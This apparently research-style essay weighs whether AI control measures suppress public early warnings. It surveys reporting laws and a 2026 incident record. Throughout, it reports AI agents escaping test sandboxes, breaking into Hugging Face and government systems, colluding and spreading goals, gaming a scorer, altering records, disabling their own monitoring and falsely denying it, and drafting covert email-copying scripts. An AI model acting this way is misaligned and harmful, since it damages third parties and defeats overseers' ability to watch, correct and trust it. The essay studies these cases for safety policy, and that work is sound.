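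The dam does harm because people overestimate how much it protects them, so the obvious remedy is to tell them its limits. The comparison also leaves out the research that control is meant to make possible. Control researchers hope to use the time before a major failure to get AIs' help with solving alignment, which could prevent that failure. Kulveit doubts that scheming AIs would do useful alignment work, so he sees little benefit in the extra time. Anyone who expects more from that work has a reason to accept the loss of early warnings.

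A commenter in the same thread asked whether Kulveit's argument supports publishing the weights of AI that can act and earn money by itself. Open weights would cause even more visible trouble than an occasional escape. The commenter saw a coherent case for publishing them, but expected that doing so would kill a great many people and make slowing down almost impossible. Someone who rejects open weights for these reasons, and hopes for warnings only from weaker AIs, has good reason to want strict control of the stronger ones.

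### Whether disclosure would remove the conflict

Kulveit's fourth step assumes that labs decide for themselves what to reveal. If they had to report every serious catch, the public could get a warning without an escape. In the first row of the table, raising the chance of a response to a catch from 20% to 50% would gain the same 6 points as allowing an escape, without the danger. Even at 40%, relaxing the safeguards would be worthwhile only if about 93% of attempts were loud, instead of 64%.

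So far, what the public learns about incidents depends heavily on who is harmed. According to Greenblatt, cited by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm third parties, while incidents inside a lab's own systems can stay hidden. What the public sees may be only "the tip of the iceberg". Anthropic did report to the government that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications during testing, but that incident involved a third party, since the model filed them on a live State Department website.

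State laws do little to correct this. AEI's *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company* points out that the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois and New York would not have required a report of the attack on Hugging Face. If a break-in at another company falls outside those laws, an attempt that a lab stopped in time probably does too.

A bill that Congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026 would require developers to report any model that tried to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, even if the attempt did no harm. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, developers would have seven days to report to the Commerce Department, which would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious reports within 48 hours.

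The executive branch has moved in the same direction. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, a White House task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official in charge of designing a process for reporting them to federal officials. The practices that three federal agencies published the next day are voluntary.

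Confidential reports would get the evidence out of the lab, and officials can order things that a safety team can't. But the reports wouldn't give the public the evidence that Kulveit thinks it needs, and officials who prefer not to act could keep quiet as easily as a company could. Some people in Washington want more disclosure. In September, ten House members wrote that Congress cannot rely on "self-selected public reporting" by companies (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*). Later that month, METR's president, Chris Painter, asked a Senate subcommittee for more public information about unwanted behaviour by agents and about how well safeguards work (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

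Any duty to report gives a lab a reason to monitor less. Suppose a lab catches 80% of attempts and publishes a fifth of those, so that outsiders hear about 16% of attempts. If a law raised the published share to 90%, outsiders would hear about more attempts unless the lab's detection rate fell below about 18%. The lab would have to neglect its monitoring badly to cancel the benefit, but it might do so if each report could drive away customers or bring an investigation. A reporting law would therefore work better alongside a duty to monitor and outside checks on whether the monitoring works.

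A company could comply with a weak reporting law by announcing only that its safeguards had performed as designed. A useful report would explain what the model tried to do, how close it came to succeeding and what would have happened if the last safeguard had failed. Outside investigators would be harder to accuse of faking the incident than the company, provided they could see the original records. Some details would have to stay private, because publishing what the safeguards detect could help the next model, or a human attacker, get past them.

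Too many reports could also make people stop paying attention. Shlegeris described to 80,000 Hours a company message channel where an alert appears each time the company detects an escape attempt. The first alert causes alarm, but eventually alerts arrive constantly and the lab is catching attempts more reliably than ever. If each alert were a public report, the hundredth would probably get less attention than the first, even if it described a more capable model.

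Disclosure also can't make a near miss as alarming as a disaster. If governments waited for deaths before fixing known faults in aircraft, they may also wait for deaths before acting on reports of an AI that a lab stopped in time. One way to avoid this is to decide on the response beforehand. Redwood Research thinks a reasonable company that catches a production model scheming should, at minimum, disclose it publicly and halt nearly all use of that model and of any other at least as capable. The company could resume only if independent safety experts judged that using the model was its best way to reduce risk, and it would first have to publish the experts' names and the reasons.

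Shlegeris guesses that companies that use known schemers won't be this responsible. A law could require them to be, and it would apply once an AI was caught scheming, even if nobody was frightened. But lawmakers would have to pass it before the first such catch, and Kulveit's argument is a reason to doubt that they would act before something had gone visibly wrong.

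## What the incidents of 2026 show

In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into other organisations' computers, and OpenAI also reported failures that stayed within its own systems. These incidents test what Kulveit and Greenblatt each expected when they argued about early warnings in 2025.

Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five known cases in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta escaped test environments and reached outside systems. The table covers these companies' breaches, some that came to light later, and the main failures that OpenAI contained.

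| When | What happened | Did it stay inside the company? | Who noticed, and when | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Models under test at Anthropic, and later at Meta, broke into outside systems | No | The companies disclosed the cases from 30 July onwards | Anthropic suspended some tests and training for several weeks |
| Before July | OpenAI's long-horizon model kept trying to get around its limits, and once posted its work in public | Mostly | OpenAI, while monitoring internal use | OpenAI paused access, added safeguards, then restored limited access |
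| 24 May to 22 June | OpenAI agents left about 17,000 posts on a disused German wiki | No | A wiki moderator, in June | OpenAI promised disclosure rules after outsiders published the story in September |
| June | An OpenAI agent reached non-public data in Australia's Medicare system | No | OpenAI, in August; it told the government in September | Australia's prime minister announced a forensic inquiry |
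| 8 to 19 July | OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face and OpenAI's own network | No | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, on 19 and 20 July | Training pauses, an outside investigation and legal inquiries |
| Summer | OpenAI agents probed US government websites | No | OpenAI disclosed it in September | A wider training pause, according to one account |
| 20 September | An OpenAI agent in training contacted an outside chatbot without permission | No | OpenAI, by 25 September | The same pause, according to OpenAI |
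| September | GPT-6.1 Astra did poorly in safety tests | Yes | OpenAI, before release | OpenAI shelved the planned October release |
| 3 and 6 October | Two OpenAI agents weakened the monitoring of AI work | Yes | OpenAI, on the same day each time | OpenAI tightened its checks and published a report on 20 October |
| Autumn | An OpenAI agent wrote scripts for secretly copying outgoing email, but never ran them | Yes | OpenAI disclosed it on 18 November | OpenAI said it was unsure of the cause |

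Most of the cases are OpenAI's, perhaps only because it looks harder for them or publishes more. Other companies' models behave in similar ways. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents running on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online during a UK government evaluation. According to Cross, this happened in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%.

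### Who noticed the breaches

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of an OpenAI test of several models' hacking ability under reduced safeguards. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working alone contacted one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

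OpenAI had signs of trouble before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, and they decided the test did not need to stop. The attack began two weeks later. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

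Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and made it public on 16 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. OpenAI began to investigate on 19 July, after an alert about unusual activity in its systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

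The incidents partly support both Kulveit and Greenblatt. As Kulveit expected, the AIs caused trouble that outsiders could see, and Hugging Face detected the attack without OpenAI's help. But Hugging Face could not have shown from its own records why the agents attacked, or that nobody at OpenAI had told them to. OpenAI's monitoring and logs supplied that evidence, which is why the break-in served as a warning about AI. No outsider would have seen the intrusion at OpenAI itself, which continued until 19 July, when the agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. Such access would help a model start a rogue internal deployment, and OpenAI's own alarm exposed it, as Greenblatt would have predicted.

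The wiki case is better evidence for Kulveit. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), agents began posting on 24 May, and a moderator noticed and started deleting their pages in June. Visitors from OpenAI's network, browsing as a person would, first appeared on 21 June, and the posts stopped the next day. If those visitors were staff investigating the posts, OpenAI knew within a month of the first one. The public learned of it on 4 September, 103 days after the first post, when outside researchers published the pages they had rebuilt from the wiki's history.

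OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. It said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question to write up in publications, and had seen the wiki posts as another example of behaviour it had already described there. OpenAI had noticed its agents misbehaving on somebody else's website, but the public got no warning until outsiders uncovered it.

The Australian case involved a different delay. According to Denar.mk's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*, an OpenAI agent reportedly reached non-public Medicare data in June, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has announced an inquiry into whether other government systems were affected. OpenAI learned of the access in August and the government in September. The government could not react until OpenAI had looked through its own records. Greenblatt had warned that even an escape might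 go unnoticed if the company missed it, and OpenAI missed this one for about two months.

Incidents are normally disclosed after long delays. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes the security company Manifold's list of 59 public incidents in which agents did harm that their operators had not intended. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. If models' time horizons double every four months, they grow by about half in 70 days, so by the time a typical incident is disclosed, labs are using noticeably more capable models than the one involved. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and only 12% named the exact model and version.

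OpenAI caught both of its October cases on the day they happened and published them about two weeks later. That is far quicker than in the wiki case, but it doesn't show that contained failures generally come to light sooner, because outsiders know only about those that a company has noticed and chosen to publish.

### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would score their answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents already had the correct answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how, and they kept going for days without gaining anything.

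A Hugging Face employee who helped write its account of the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was exploring what it could do, somewhat cautiously. This makes the attack weak evidence about schemers. Greenblatt expected an AI that wanted power to stay quiet until it could win, but these agents were trying to pass a test and had little reason to avoid a scandal. Kulveit's argument began with AIs that try to take over and fail, and nobody has shown that these agents tried to take over.

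Two findings are harder to explain as ordinary cheating. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the others could learn something. OpenAI also found agents that had stopped working on their tasks and were collecting access and information because it might be useful to the group. Goals had spread between agents, and a few agents had adopted aims that no developer had given any of them. Other agents refused to take part because they thought the attack was wrong.

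The agents also tried to alter the records of what they had done. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), they rarely seemed to want to deceive people, and the deception they planned was aimed at the automatic scorer. But Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, points out in Planned Obsolescence that a person reviewing the agents' work might rely on the same records. She thinks the agents could easily have hidden more from people if they had cared to.

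Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover that starts inside an AI company. She thinks leading agents will probably be able to set up a covert, lasting rogue deployment within another six months. These are one investigator's impressions, and nobody can measure the distance to a takeover. Her reasoning is more useful than the fraction. The agents' scale, cooperation and persistence had all increased at once, and she thinks one more jump of that size could give agents a strong motive to stay hidden.

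The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a reason not to take comfort from any of these motives. Writing about OpenAI's long-horizon model, he noted that models seemed to be escaping mostly to report that they had finished a task, which is why people found out. Escapes for other reasons might never be discovered. Suppose observers notice 90% of careless breaches but only 5% of those an AI tries to hide. If there were 20 of each, the public would know of 18 careless breaches and one hidden one. We can therefore learn a lot from the incidents of 2026 about how careless agents fail, but very little about how many patient ones there are.

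### Whether control would have prevented the attack

In their 2025 exchange, Greenblatt asked Kulveit for an example of an event that control would prevent, that would do a lot to make society respond, and that would carry little existential risk. The attack on Hugging Face comes closer to meeting all three conditions than any event either of them could have cited then.

OpenAI's own account suggests that it meets the first. The company was already monitoring the reasoning of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents, but not the agents in this test. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team to the activity more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software that its customers' models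 run with.

The failure therefore happened largely because OpenAI had methods that would probably have worked but had not applied them where it was testing its models' most dangerous skill. This is encouraging about the methods but less so about the people using them, since the plan to get work out of untrusted AI depends on labs applying safeguards everywhere it runs. Even a small gap in coverage can matter because labs run so many agents. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands. If there were 20,000, only 6% took part in the unauthorised communication.

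Nobody outside OpenAI has checked its claim that monitoring would have prevented the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. They spent six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

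They also admit they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stand by their findings. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for this arrangement and wanted companies to give a neutral party the kind of access that US air-crash investigators get. The commenter thought that if companies refused, lawmakers should consider requiring this access after incidents of a certain severity.

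Greenblatt's third condition also seems to hold, at least for the attack itself. OpenAI could stop the test runs, and the agents had no evident plan to survive being stopped. The damage was limited compared with what a power-seeking AI might have done with the same access.

It is less clear what would have happened if OpenAI had caught the agents first. Kulveit would point to May and June, when staff saw warning signs but the tests continued. This counts against the idea that catching an AI makes a lab stop. But the staff had not understood what they were seeing, and a clear alert that hundreds of agents were planning to attack another company might have been harder to dismiss. The best evidence is how OpenAI responded to failures it did understand.

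### How the companies responded

OpenAI acted on one mostly contained failure before the attack on Hugging Face made headlines. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had given up when they reached the limits of their test environment, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI paused its staff's access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, and restored limited access after adding safeguards. By 20 July, access had been back for several weeks, so the pause must have come before the attack itself.

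The pause counts against Kulveit's expectation that a lab would change nothing after catching its own model misbehaving. But it affected one internal model, and the public heard about it only after the company was satisfied that it had dealt with the problem.

The response to the Hugging Face attack was much larger. OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed major training runs. For two weeks in August, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models meant for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The company now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. Staff should pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false. Mowshowitz quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief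 executive, as saying "I think it is a good time to slow down."

OpenAI ties these steps to the attack, though it was also worried about how capable its forthcoming Astra model was. Anthropic suspended some tests and training after disclosing breaches, but the breaches may not have been the only reason.

Late in September, OpenAI announced a wider pause, covering nearly all training, testing and other use in which its most capable models could operate tools. The company's report attributed the pause to the agent that had contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September, which would mean that one of the year's least harmful incidents led to one of its broadest pauses. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to the agents that had probed government websites over the summer, which would make it another reaction by OpenAI to trouble in public systems.

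OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a leading product it had planned to release, because of what its own tests had found. This is the strongest example of a company responding to something outsiders had not seen. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* says it had reportedly shown more deception than earlier models.

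However, this happened after two months of public scrutiny, and nobody knows what OpenAI would have done with the same results in June. The attack on Hugging Face may have made the company more willing to act on its own test results. If so, an external incident helped persuade it to take a contained one seriously, and Kulveit could fairly claim some credit for that.

In October, the response was milder again. On the 3rd, an agent switched off alerts to OpenAI's security team because it took an instruction not to send messages to cover the alerts too. On the 6th, a second agent removed the monitoring from a program it was rewriting, then told the user that it had not. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that another agent had warned the second never to disable the monitoring, even temporarily. Neither case was severe enough for OpenAI's system to stop work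 automatically.

Interfering with monitoring is about as direct a threat to control as an agent can pose, yet OpenAI responded to these cases with repairs rather than a pause. It is making such interference harder for agents and, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. This response may be proportionate, since nobody outside the company was hurt, OpenAI noticed at once, and the agents may only have followed routine instructions too literally. But a lab that had caught its first scheming model might see something very similar and find the same innocent explanation just as plausible.

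OpenAI may be reporting its contained failures partly because of embarrassment over the wiki, an earlier failure that got out. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reported that after the wiki story broke, the company said it was "past time" to set standards for sharing misalignment incidents. OpenAI has since published a framework, followed by accounts of the October cases and, on 18 November, an account of the email scripts, which Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes.

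OpenAI could still decide to publish less. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. Thousands of posts on a forgotten wiki do not clearly count as either, and an agent writing a harmful script without running it seems even less likely to.

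### How governments responded

Breaches outside the labs drew in officials who could demand answers. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI while investigating the Hugging Face attack, and other states asked the company to preserve documents, according to Axios. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the same attack in September. Reports also tie the House bill to let the government shut down risky models, and Australia's inquiry into the Medicare breach, directly to particular incidents.

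Other government action followed the Hugging Face attack but was not necessarily a result of it. On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition regulator, confirmed that the agency was investigating several AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

The day before, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It was signed ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and less than three weeks after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for the industry to pace its progress, so the dates alone are not enough to tell how much any incident contributed.

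Trump also vowed that day never to "stifle" AI. The warnings reached him, but he declined to slow AI development. CNA reports that the incidents have fuelled calls for tighter oversight in the United States and abroad, but that Trump, on the advice of AI executives, has urged the industry to police itself.

Kulveit was therefore right that limited harm outside a lab would get attention, including from people whom a lab's private findings would not reach. No one has shown that a contained failure was the main cause of any government response to a particular incident. By late 2026, however, the attention had led to investigations, promises and proposals, but no binding federal limit on training. Much of the value he sees in early warnings depends on what people do after the first few months.

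A larger incident might do more to change policy, but it might also have to involve an AI that is harder to stop. Nothing in the record suggests that the next incident will be both large enough to change policy and small enough to survive. The record also doesn't show that governments would have ignored a well-documented failure that was contained. In most of the cases they had to judge, either the company had already fixed the immediate problem or someone else had already suffered a breach.

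### Repairing failures one at a time

In these cases, OpenAI found a failure, worked out what had gone wrong, added tests and safeguards, and continued. It replayed some of the long-horizon model's earlier misbehaviour with the new safeguards in place and found that they caught considerably more of it. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Mowshowitz praised the company for taking the model offline and publishing a candid report, but thought it did not appreciate how serious its findings were.

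He objects that the model knew about its restrictions and worked around them whenever they got in the way of its task. Monitoring can catch some of these attempts and better training can make them rarer, but he does not accept either as a lasting solution while the tendency remains and models get better at evading restrictions. He writes that a company is "sitting on a time bomb" if it keeps patching the latest symptom, but that the approach can work if the company uses each failure to find the underlying problem.

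Patching could even make a lab feel safer than it is. Suppose the same tendency can lead a model to break its limits in 100 ways, and the lab's monitors can detect 80 of them. If the lab fixes every kind of failure it detects, it will eventually record no failures, even though the 20 kinds it can't detect remain. The lab would then have more confidence in its model and fewer incidents to learn from.

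The order of events in 2026 fits this worry. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after the long-horizon model and again after the Hugging Face incident, and in October its agents interfered with the monitoring. But we would also expect repeated incidents if the company was running many more agents and looking more carefully. If repairs halved the failure rate per agent while the number of agents quadrupled, the number of failures would still double. Without published rates, nobody outside the company can tell whether the models are getting better or worse.

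OpenAI also looked for causes, and found that models had probed the limits of the test environment more often as one training run progressed and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. It now rewards models for stopping or asking for help when a task is impossible. This addresses a plausible cause of the Hugging Face attack. A good test of the new training would be whether it also reduced kinds of misbehaviour that it had not targeted. Mowshowitz's best guess in August was that heavier use of reinforcement learning on long tasks was causing much of the misalignment. If he is right, OpenAI would have to change how it makes its models more capable, which would be more expensive than adding another monitor.

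In September, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. The proposal would change the usual practice of 2026, when training continued until an incident gave the company a reason to stop.

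How much a safety case would help depends on who judges it and how sceptical they are. If only the developer reviews it, it might do little more than record the developer's confidence. OpenAI had tested and approved the isolated environment that its agents escaped in July. If it had written a safety case in June, it would probably have cited those tests, and the case would have been wrong. Redwood Research discounts reassuring test results because of this kind of error.

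A convincing case would also have to cover failures that nobody has seen yet, so listing past incidents and their fixes would not be enough. OpenAI says of the October cases that it does not "yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior". Until it has one, it cannot argue that its models will leave their monitoring alone. It would have to rely on control instead and show that it notices such interference quickly, as it did both times in October. But OpenAI also says in the same report that agents had launched software with monitoring switched off in several other cases, and it would have to explain those too.
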